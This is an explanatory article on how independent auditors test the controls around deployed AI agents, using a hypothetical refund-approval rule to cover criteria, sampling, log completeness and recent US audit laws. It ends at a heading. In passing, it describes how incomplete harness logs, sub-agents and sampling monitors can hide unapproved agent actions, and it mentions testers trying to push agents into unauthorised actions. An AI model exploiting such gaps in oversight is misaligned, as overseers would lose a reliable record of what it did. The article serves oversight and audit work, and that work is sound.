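# How an independent auditor tests the controls on AI agents

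## What an audit of AI agent controls sets out to show

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records and pay out money, and they usually limit what an agent may do. In an audit of AI agent controls, someone independent of the people who run the agent examines whether those limits worked over a stated period.

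### Agents and their controls

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the code that runs the agent, calls tools for the model and usually writes the log of what happened. To refund a customer, the model writes a structured request, which might contain the name of a refund tool, an order number and an amount. The harness passes that request to the payment system and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. This exchange is a tool call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments in this way. Because the harness usually logs the actions it carries out, an auditor has to keep in mind that one fault can damage both the actions and the log.

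A control is a rule, mechanism or human step meant to prevent an unwanted agent action, or to detect and correct it. A spending limit inside the payment system prevents overspending, because a request above the limit fails whatever the model has written. An alert sent to a supervisor when one customer receives three refunds in a day detects a possible problem after the money has gone, but the supervisor can still stop a fourth payment and try to recover the first three. Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, thinks organisations with agents probably have some controls already, and mentions human approval before high-impact actions, logs of the agent's activity and access rights tied to roles. A log is a weak control by itself because it detects nothing until somebody reads it.

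### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's AI agent pays refunds to customers. One control, R-1, requires a person to approve each refund above $500 before payment. The retailer asks an auditor whether R-1 worked from 1 January to 30 June 2026.

Staff record their approvals in a ticket system that the agent cannot write to, so the agent cannot manufacture an approval there. However, the ticket system and the payment records share no identifier, and no simple query can join them. For each refund, a person has to find the likely ticket, read it, and judge whether it approves that payment and whether the approval came first.

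Nian and colleagues describe three results a program can return when it checks a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" against a record: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. They show that a single missing field can leave a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log holds. R-1 is a borderline case because a program looking for a matching number can't decide it, but a patient reader usually can. That reading takes time, which will limit how many refunds the auditor can check.

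### Design, presence and operation

"Did R-1 work?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

The auditor first checks the rule's design, which means asking whether the rule would stop what the retailer wants to stop if everyone followed it. Much of this is desk work. For example, R-1 sets its limit per refund, so an agent that paid $900 as two refunds of $450 would never trigger it. A retailer worried about large losses to one customer may need a different rule, and testing whether R-1 is followed won't show whether it was the right one.

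A rule can be sound but exist only in a policy document. To check whether R-1 was in place, the auditor can follow one refund from the customer's request through the ticket to the payment. The result applies only to the day of that refund.

Operating effectiveness is much harder to establish. It means that the control worked as designed every time it should have during the period. A properly approved refund in May doesn't show that the control worked during a week in February, when the approver may have been on leave and a colleague may have bypassed the step to clear a queue. Most of the auditor's work goes into testing operating effectiveness, and it makes sense to do this only for controls whose design has already held up, because a badly designed control can work exactly as designed for six months without protecting anyone.

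### How this differs from testing a model

Much of what people call AI auditing examines models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes outside assurance at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, as largely confined to narrow technical subjects. It cites evaluations by the specialist organisations METR (dangerous capabilities), Apollo Research (scheming and deception) and Irregular (offensive cyber skills). Testers set the conditions both in capability evaluations, which examine what a model can do, and in safety evaluations, which examine how it behaves when testers put it under pressure or try to misuse it.

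An audit of controls examines what an agent did during its ordinary work in one organisation. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up customer records, then writes and sends an email for the person operating it. A day later, whoever received the email complains that it revealed information the agent should have kept private. Testing before deployment may have made this less likely, but even good results cannot establish what the agent did, whether it broke policy or who was responsible. Before deployment, an inspector can read the code and configuration but cannot examine behaviour that has not yet occurred.

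Safety tests of a model and an audit of the controls around it can have different results. For example, a model may pass every safety test even though the firm using it has let its approvals lapse. A payment limit may also work without fail when the model it applies to has poor test scores.

Gomez and colleagues sort audits into model, system and governance levels. R-1 belongs at the system level, where auditors test whether controls work in live operation. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT audit skills to transfer well to this level. They also judge that system-level assurance stays valid longer than assurance about a model, because logging and access controls change less often than models and the techniques for getting round their safeguards. This may apply less well to agents, because a retailer can swap the underlying model or rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon, and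 either change may affect whether a control still works.

In *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust*, Brown (2026) reports that Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, thinks that AI auditing lacks standardised frameworks across industries and that organisations are devising their own. Because there is no settled standard, the method described here borrows from financial auditing, where auditors have long tested, for example, whether a manager approved an invoice before the company paid it. Applying financial audit standards to an AI agent is an analogy, which is close for R-1 but will be looser for controls that have no counterpart in an accounts department.

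### Attestation reports, certificates and internal audit reports

An attestation report gives an independent practitioner's conclusion on a stated subject, judged against stated criteria. The best-known example in technology is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the controls as they stood on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results, including failures. The audit of R-1 most resembles a Type 2 engagement, and its conclusion does not have to be a plain yes or no.

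A certificate is much less detailed. A certification body issues one when it finds that an organisation's management system conforms to a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI. A customer can learn from the certificate that the organisation met the standard, but not how many refunds went out unapproved. People use the term "certification" loosely. Gomez and colleagues, for example, list SOC 2 among "security certifications", although a SOC 2 engagement ends in a report that may contain unfavourable findings.

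Internal audit is a function within the organisation. Gomez and colleagues describe it as giving independent assurance over governance, risk management and controls, and reporting directly to the board. Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, so they can often see more than an outside auditor would. Some organisations hire an outside firm to do some or all of the work. The report is for the board and senior management. An outsider who relies on it may have to trust auditors who work for the same employer as the people they audit.

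### Where the demand comes from

The legal pressure for audits comes mainly from concern about the largest AI developers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, explains that companies once had to document how they manage AI risk, but now increasingly have to show that their processes work as intended.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. A developer qualifies if it trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup>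 computing operations and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The auditor must report material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and describe the method. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

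The Illinois audit covers the developer's compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure. A retailer that runs a refund agent on another company's model has no obligations under that law. Congress may also change the rules. As introduced in the House in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revision that would allow more protective state laws. The full text had not been published by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared.

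In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI audits. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require any company to be audited. R-1 is the retailer's own rule, so an audit of it would fall outside the definition unless some state law made the control necessary.

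Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal pledge, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

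None of these measures creates a general duty to audit deployed agents. A retailer that commissions an audit does so for its own reasons, perhaps because its board, an insurer or a business partner has asked for it.

### Who can be independent

Independence in the ordinary sense depends on who appoints the auditor, who pays, who can dismiss the auditor, and whether the auditor built the control. The Illinois law deals mostly with money. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have much the same problem. A common remedy is to give a board committee, rather than the managers whose work is being examined, the power to appoint and dismiss the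 auditor.

AB 1405 is stricter about prior involvement. Registered auditors may not evaluate a control that they materially designed, implemented or operated. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the preceding 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company until the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban to 12 months after the audit, but the enacted text does not. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

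In the refund case, these tests disqualify the firm that installed the approval step and anyone who recently ran the refund desk. If the head of customer service can end the auditor's contract, the retailer should move that power to the board before the audit begins. An auditor is also less independent if it checks the agent with software built on the same model.

### The order of work

With an independent auditor in place, the work on R-1 runs in this order:

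1. Fix the criteria, the stated requirements against which the auditor will judge the control.
2. Establish that the population is complete, so that it holds every refund to which R-1 should have applied.
3. Choose how to test the control.
4. Select the refunds to examine.
5. Make sure the tests cover the whole of January to June.
6. Evaluate exceptions, the tested refunds that appear not to meet the criteria.
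7. Report the findings with enough evidence for another person to repeat the checks.

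## Writing the criteria before looking at the records

The auditor settles the wording of the criteria before reading any approval or payment from the period. Otherwise, two auditors could read the same six months of tickets, interpret the criteria differently, and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. For example, the retailer's managers might describe R-1 as requiring a person to approve every refund. That is wrong, since R-1 applies only above $500, and it is too vague to test. It doesn't specify who may approve, whether an approval after the payment counts, or whether a supervisor who agreed to $600 also agreed to the $900 that went out.

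The auditor needs to know which systems hold the records and which fields they contain when writing the criteria, because a requirement is useless if no record could confirm it. A blank ticket form and a few tickets from December 2025, before the audit period began, would be enough to show this.

### What makes criteria suitable

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants. One of them, ISAE 3000, covers assurance on matters other than past financial information, such as whether a company's internal controls operated effectively over a period. It therefore fits an audit of R-1 more closely than the standards for auditing accounts do. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an auditor may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, which means that they have five characteristics:

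- Relevance: the result helps the people who will use the report to make decisions. If the retailer's board wants to know whether it can trust the agent with larger refunds, a criterion about how quickly staff answer approval requests won't help it.
- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. A version of R-1 that ignored the amount would pass a $900 payment on a $600 approval. (Completeness of the population is a separate matter, and concerns whether any refunds are missing from it.)
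- Reliability: different auditors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the result is free from bias. If the head of the refund desk drafted the criteria and exempted the busiest weeks, the control would look better than it was.
- Understandability: the users can understand the result without, for example, learning the ticket system's status codes.

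Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. There can also be more than one suitable way to measure the same thing. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures may be sound and still give different results, so a reader has to know which one the auditor used.

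ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests a quick test for laws and regulations that also works for company rules. The auditor asks whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both be properly prepared under the rule. If so, the rule is probably too vague to serve as criteria by itself. "A person approves every refund" fails this test, because one auditor could report no failures and another several hundred without either misreading the rule.

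One company wrote R-1 for itself, and the IAASB is more cautious about criteria designed for a single engagement. Such criteria are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, and ideally the report's users, or whoever hired the auditor, acknowledge that the criteria suit their purpose. In the refund case, the board should agree to R-1's wording, and the report should print it in full.

### The four parts of an auditable claim

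Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt these preconditions to the statements that organisations make about their agents. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. The policy, and which version of it.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records needed to settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who or what writes each one.
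4. The decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

An auditor can't test the claim "Our agent is safe" because it doesn't specify what the records would have to show. The criteria also identify who writes each record, because a record's value depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A log written only by the agent's harness can't support a claim about every action, since the log would look the same if the harness had omitted a forbidden one.

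Zhao and colleagues adapt the three results that Nian and colleagues describe for single actions into verdicts on claims about many actions. A claim is contradicted when the records show that even one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant time. A claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

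### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented teaching example. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of that statement covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and the auditor judges them against version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each email must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each write their own log.

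This version is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Anyone who saw only the firm's statement beside the verdict would think the audit had covered more than it did.

One email passes because the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash. Another email, sent to a press address on 6 March, has only a confirmation from the agent's chat interface, and the server's log shows no approval for it. If that log is complete, this email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

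The confirmation does not count as an authorisation because the agent's own interface wrote it. It shows only that the interface logged an event under somebody's account, and no independent record connects that event to permission to send this file to this address. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, stating that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". However, the draft leaves each organisation to set its own policy, and here P-7 makes a grant compulsory. If P-7 had accepted confirmations in the chat window, the missing grant would not have been a breach, but the auditor would still have had only the agent's record of any confirmation. The verdict does not show that the user didn't want the email sent.

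Two more emails are undecidable. For one, the firm lost an hour of the server's log in a storage migration, so the missing grant may never have existed or may have disappeared with the log. The other appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, and came from a shared account that a person could have used.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method. They also leave out sampling and materiality (how large a failure must be to matter). An audit of R-1 needs both, so the retailer's criteria have to cover them in addition to the four parts.

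### R-1 in full

The auditor and the retailer agree on this wording:

> For every refund above $500 that the agent pays from 1 January to 30 June 2026, an authorised person approves the refund before payment, and the approval names the order, the payee and the amount paid.

The auditor checks each refund against the rule's five attributes. A refund that fails any one of them is a deviation, a confirmed case in which the control did not operate as the criteria require. A missing record is a separate category under the criteria.

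| Attribute | Deviation | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The approver was authorised | The approver was not on the retailer's list of approvers that day | Nobody kept the list for that day |
| The approval came before payment | The approval time is later than the payment time | The ticket or the payment record has no time |
| The approval names the order | The ticket names another order, or none | Only part of the ticket survives |
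| The approval names the payee | The money went to someone else, or the ticket names nobody | The payment record does not identify the payee |
| The approval names the amount actually paid | The two amounts differ, or the ticket gives none | Someone edited the ticket later and the system kept no earlier version |

An intact ticket that states no amount is a deviation, because R-1 requires the approval to state one. A refund with no ticket is also a deviation if the ticket system's records are complete for the period when someone could have approved the payment. If the system lost tickets from that period, the refund is undecidable, and the auditor reports the loss separately as a record-keeping problem.

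Small choices of wording can decide many cases. If a supervisor approves $900 and the agent pays $850, the refund is a deviation because the approval does not name the amount paid. The retailer could instead have required that the payment not exceed the approved amount. Either rule works if the auditor knows in advance which one applies. A refund of exactly $500 falls outside R-1, and the date of payment determines whether a refund belongs to the period. A colleague who covers for an absent supervisor counts as authorised only if they were on the list of approvers that day.

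However carefully the parties draft the rule, the auditor can't test some things. A ticket can show that a supervisor approved $742 for a particular order, but not that the supervisor read or understood the customer's request. R-1 does not require either.

### "Every refund" and "no more than 5%"

The criteria also need a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still judge the control effective. For R-1 it is 5%, at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, if the true deviation rate is above 5%, the auditor's sampling method will wrongly pass the control at most one time in twenty.

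An auditor can reach different conclusions from the same evidence depending on whether the criterion is "every refund has a valid approval" or "no more than 5% of refunds lack one." In this constructed case, R-1 applied to 12,262 refunds. The auditor would have to examine all of them to support the first criterion, and a single confirmed deviation would contradict it. The second criterion allows some deviations, and a sample can support it. But 5% of 12,262 is 613, so the control could pass with 613 refunds that had no valid approval. Each refund is above $500, so together they would total more than $306,500.

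A board member who hears that the control "was effective" may not expect that. The board should therefore see the number 613 beside the percentage when it agrees to the rate. If it finds 613 too many, it can ask for a lower rate and pay for a larger sample. The tolerable rate is also based on the number of refunds rather than their dollar value, so an unapproved refund of $40,000 counts the same as one of $501. If the board cares about single large losses, it has to add a separate criterion for them before testing starts.

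Under R-1, staff must still approve every refund above $500. The agreed 5% tolerable rate applies only to the auditor's conclusion about whether the control is effective. If a sample contains three deviations but still supports a rate below 5%, the auditor can report that the control met the 5% criterion, but must also report that R-1 failed on those three refunds.

### Where the criteria can come from

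R-1 comes from the retailer's own policy, the natural source when the question is whether a company followed its own rules. The policy may not be neutral, because the people who run a control may also have written the rule. Unless something indicates otherwise, the IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and they are relevant to the users. This presumption doesn't cover a company's own policy, so the auditor has to assess whether it is suitable.

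The published standards are less specific. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system made up of policies, governance structures and management processes, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). ICAEW says that a similar standard, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, is not suitable as criteria for assurance until someone converts it into control objectives specific to the organisation. The same reasoning applies to 42001, which can lead a company to have a rule like R-1 but leaves the company to write it.

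The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several relevant projects, but none supplies a ready test for an approval step. Its AI Risk Management Framework is guidance with no direct route to certification. A July 2026 draft, AI 300-1, offers templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so the templates have no defined field for an approval gate, as Zhao and colleagues point out. An August draft, AI 200-2, covers the evaluation of AI systems. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST CAISI Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also helping industry develop security and identity protocols for agents. These might eventually make it easier to prove who approved what.

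The security project OWASP publishes a list of risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which is most useful for deciding what the records should contain. For example, Zhao and colleagues note that one entry calls for logging the values that determine what an action does, such as the recipient of a message. For R-1, these would be the order, the payee and the amount. An auditor could not check three of R-1's five attributes from a log entry that contains only "refund tool called".

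AIUC-1 is the only one of these sources designed for certifying agents in use. It is a commercial standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with more than 50 controls. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that accredited auditors assess the controls each year and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter between audits. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, uses a refund agent as an example. The evidence in that example is the agent's tool permissions, transaction limits and tool-call records. Human approval is only a supplemental control that the organisation may select. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions. A good result would show that the agent and its limits withstood those attempts, but not whether staff approved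 the real refunds in February.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear losses on agents they certify. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

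| Source | What the auditor of R-1 still has to define |
|---|---|
| The retailer's own policy | Which records prove an approval, what counts as a deviation, the tolerable rate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The specific rule, and then everything in the row above |
| NIST's drafts and guidance | Whether a person must approve at all, and what the approval must contain |
| OWASP's agentic list | Which control answers each risk, and how often that control may fail |
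| AIUC-1 | Whether human approval is in scope, who may give it, and what deviation rate is acceptable in real refunds |

An auditor who borrows from any of these has to record the version, and do the same for the company's own policy. AIUC, for instance, issued a release of AIUC-1 on 15 July 2026, two weeks after the retailer's period ended. It would be unfair to judge a refund from March against requirements that first appeared in July. If the retailer had raised the $500 limit in April, the criteria would need to list both limits with their dates.

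### Criteria that need judgement

Checking R-1 mostly means comparing names, times and amounts. Suppose instead that an agent emails customers and must not disclose anything sensitive. Zhao and colleagues exclude rules like this from their method because no log field can show whether the agent followed them. A person has to read the emails, and people disagree about what is sensitive.

The auditor can narrow the rule by listing the information it covers, such as card numbers, health information and other customers' details. Examples then show how the rule applies. An email that quotes another customer's address is a breach, but one that repeats the recipient's own order number is not. The most useful examples to write down are hard cases, such as whether an email to a shared family account discloses health information if it names a medicine that one member of the family returned. The auditor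 and the company decide, and add the answer and the reason to the criteria. The examples should come from outside the audit period, so that nobody shapes the rule around emails that will later be tested.

Two readers then judge the same emails separately, without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles the disagreements. This directly checks reliability as the IAASB uses the word. But the raw percentage of agreement can mislead when breaches are rare. Suppose each reader flags 4 emails out of 100, and only 2 of those are the same. The readers agree on 96 emails, which looks excellent, but they flagged 6 different emails between them and agreed on only 2 of those. If each had picked 4 emails at random, they would still have agreed on about 92 of the 100. The auditor should therefore look at agreement on the flagged emails. Even good agreement there doesn't prove that the readers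 are right, because they may both make the same mistakes.

If the readers can't agree after practice, the criteria are not suitable. The auditor may still be able to test one part of the rule, for example that no email contained a full card number. The IAASB allows an engagement on only the part that has suitable criteria, and notes that the report may need to say clearly that it does not cover the whole.

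R-1 also needs a little clarification. A supervisor may reply "go ahead" to a request that lists the order, payee and amount. The parties could reasonably decide that this reply adopts the details in the request, and that "go ahead" in reply to a request without an amount does not name an amount. The criteria should include both examples.

### Why the wording must not follow the results

Suppose a company requires its staff to answer an agent's alerts within an hour. An auditor tests 100 alerts and finds 8 late answers, the slowest after 80 minutes. The head of operations explains that everyone had always taken "an hour" loosely, and proposes 90 minutes. None of the answers would then count as late, but only because the rule had been changed to fit the sample while the staff's behaviour stayed the same.

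A change like this also undermines the confidence level, which assumes that the auditor decided what counts as a deviation without knowing what was in the sample. Suppose a control's true deviation rate is above the tolerable rate under each of five possible wordings. With one wording fixed in advance, the control has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the parties can pick the wording with the best result, and the five results are independent with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. Real wordings overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the auditor could no longer claim 95% confidence.

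Auditors can make the same mistake in the other direction. An auditor might notice that one supervisor approved forty refunds in two minutes and decide that these were not real approvals. R-1 requires only that an authorised person approve each refund and that the approval include certain details, so the speed of the approvals does not make the forty refunds deviations. Allowing such quick approvals may be a serious weakness in the design of R-1, and the auditor should report it as one.

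To guard against both mistakes, the two sides agree a dated worksheet before the auditor receives any records from the period. Zhao and colleagues use a one-page form that starts with the claim as the organisation first stated it, followed by the four parts of the auditable version. It also has lines for the result, gaps in the evidence and what no record could show. For R-1, the worksheet would also include the five attributes, the examples, the tolerable rate, and how undecidable refunds will count towards that rate. The auditor and the board committee sign the worksheet, and the committee should keep its own copy from that day because anyone can backdate a document.

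Changing the criteria is sometimes justified. Testing might reveal that nobody had considered refunds paid as store credit, and the parties then have to decide whether these count as payments. The IAASB's rules on changing the terms of an engagement are a good model. Under them, the auditor may not agree to a change without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence from before the change. Difficulty in finding enough evidence does not justify a switch to a weaker form of assurance. In the store credit example, the auditor would add a dated amendment with the reason, keep the original wording on the worksheet, and report the number of deviations both with and without the store credit refunds.

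## Establishing that the population is complete

The population is every time the control should have operated during the period. For R-1, that means every refund above $500 that the agent paid from January to June. An auditor who draws a sample from a list learns only about the items on that list. If the auditor samples from the agent's log and the harness paid some refunds without logging them, the auditor would miss those refunds even after reading every entry.

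The same problem arises in financial audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, states in paragraph .17 that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes the omitted items. To look for sales that a company never recorded, for example, the auditor can start from shipping documents. The paragraph concerns tests of amounts in accounts, so applying it to a control is an analogy, but a close one. The log corresponds to the sales ledger and the payments to the shipping documents.

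Suppose an agent pays 1,000 refunds. Its log contains 900 of them, all with valid approvals, and omits the other 100, which nobody approved. The true deviation rate is 10%, but a sample of any size from the log will show a rate of zero.

Sampling risk is the risk that a properly drawn sample leads to a different conclusion than testing every item would. A larger sample reduces that risk but does not fix an incomplete list. The PCAOB treats the choice of an unsuitable procedure as a separate risk, which remains even when the auditor examines every item. R-1's 95% confidence level therefore covers only the refunds that the auditor could have selected. The missing refunds may also differ from the rest, since a crash that stops the harness from writing its log may also make it skip the approval step.

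### Agents, actions and occasions

The auditor builds the population in three layers: all the agents, all their relevant actions, and all the occasions on which the control should have operated. The auditor starts with the agents because if one is missing, its actions will be missing too.

Most organisations can produce some inventory of their agents, but a team that set one up without telling anyone won't be on it. The auditor compares the inventory with records that exist for other reasons:

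| Record | Agents it can reveal | Agents it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials (the keys and accounts through which software uses a system) | Any with its own access to payments or customer data | One that uses an employee's login |
| Bills from model providers | One that a team pays for but never registered | One that runs on the company's own hardware or a supplier's account |
| Network records | One that contacts a model provider from the company's network | One that a supplier hosts elsewhere |

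For R-1, the most useful of these are the credentials at the payment processor, the outside company that moves the money, because no software can request a refund without one. The auditor asks the processor for every credential that could issue refunds during the period, including any the retailer has since cancelled, and traces each one to an agent, a person or another program. In the refund case, the agent has its own credential, which separates its refunds from those staff issue by hand. A forgotten test copy of the agent might have a different credential.

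An agent may also delegate part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The first agent's log may then show only the handoff, with the payment recorded in the sub-agent's log, which the harness may delete when the sub-agent finishes. If the sub-agent pays through the same credential, the processor's records still contain the payment. If it has its own credential, the auditor has to add the payments made through that credential to the population. Zhao and colleagues leave responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work, so the criteria for R-1 should state that a sub-agent's refunds count as the agent's own.

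For the second layer, actions, the auditor must decide what counts as one action. A harness that receives no response from the payment processor may send the same request again. Its log then holds two requests, but the processor may have made one payment or two. R-1 applies to payments, so the auditor counts payments. If a customer received $700 twice, both payments belong in the population, even though the agent initiated only one.

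An export that uses a different time zone from the retailer's can include actions from outside the period and omit actions from inside it. Suppose the retailer works in New York and the processor's export uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). An export from 1 January to 30 June in UTC starts at 7 p.m. on 31 December in New York and stops at 8 p.m. on 30 June. It includes five hours from before the period and leaves out the last four hours of the period. The criteria should specify the time zone and whether the payment date is the day the processor accepted the refund or the day the money arrived.

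Some logs may also have been deleted before the auditor starts. If the harness deletes its logs after 90 days and the auditor starts on 15 July, the logs from before 16 April are gone. The retailer should switch off deletion before the audit period begins. The auditor looks for gaps in the remaining logs by counting the entries for each day, asking about any day with unusually few, and checking for breaks in the entry numbers.

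Some monitoring tools are designed to save storage by keeping only a fraction of activity records. A tool set to keep 10% would have records of about 1,000 out of 10,000 refunds. Its dashboard may multiply that count by ten and show a total close to 10,000, so the missing records are easy to overlook. The auditor also can't treat the records the tool kept as a representative sample, because they may be mostly errors or slow responses.

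The third layer is the occasions on which the control should have operated. A common mistake is to start from evidence that it did operate, such as the list of approvals in the ticket system. A refund that nobody approved has no ticket, so it is missing from that list. Similarly, to test whether an alert goes out after a customer's third refund in a day, the auditor has to start from customers who had three refunds in a day, because the list of alerts contains only the cases in which the alert worked.

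It is also safer for the auditor to obtain every refund and pick out those above $500 than to ask for a filtered list. For instance, a filter that compares amounts as text instead of numbers sorts "1000" before "500", because 1 comes before 5, and so leaves out a $1,000 refund.

### Checking files that the retailer supplies

The auditor usually depends on the retailer for these lists. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, has one paragraph on information that a company produces and another on information that it receives from outside and passes on.

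Paragraph .10 covers the first kind, which includes the agent log. The auditor has to test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the company's controls over them. The auditor also has to judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. A log that rounds amounts to the nearest hundred dollars would not be precise enough for R-1.

Paragraph .10A covers information that the company received electronically from an external source, such as a list of refunds that the retailer's finance team downloaded from the processor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes. The auditor then tests whether the company modified the information, or tests the controls over its handling.

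Paragraph .10 is the older requirement. Paragraph .10A applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it first covers 2026 for companies that use the calendar year, according to the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, had asked for a delay, arguing in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the requirement was too unclear to implement successfully. The policy statement kept the date but relaxed enforcement. Auditors may omit the separate test for modifications if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable, but they must still understand the source and the company's process. The PCAOB (2025) postponed some other standards until 15 December 2026,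 but those came from a different set of amendments.

These paragraphs bind auditors of financial statements and do not apply directly to R-1. They still describe what the auditor of R-1 needs to establish, and four steps put them into practice:

1. Obtain the query. The auditor asks for the exact code or filter settings that produced the file and checks the dates, time zone, amounts and payment statuses. A query that returns only refunds with a ticket number would remove the refunds most likely to be deviations.
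2. Watch or repeat the extraction. The auditor either sits with the employee who runs the query or runs it with read-only access. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, under AS 1105. For the processor's records, it is better still to have the processor send them straight to the auditor, because the retailer then has no opportunity to change them.
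3. Compare counts and totals. The number of refunds and their total value in the file should match the figures in the source system. The auditor then compares the total value with another record, such as the retailer's bank statements. A file with exactly 10,000 rows is suspicious because the export may have stopped at a limit. The auditor needs both figures, because the number of refunds can be right when some of the amounts are wrong.
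4. Freeze and hash the file. The auditor saves an untouched copy, calculates its hash, and records the hash with the date and the name of the person who supplied the file. All further work uses a second copy. Another person can later recalculate the hash to confirm that they have the same file.

The hash can only detect changes made to the file after the auditor calculates it. If 98 refunds were already missing, the hash would not show that they were missing.

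### Reconciling the log with the processor's records

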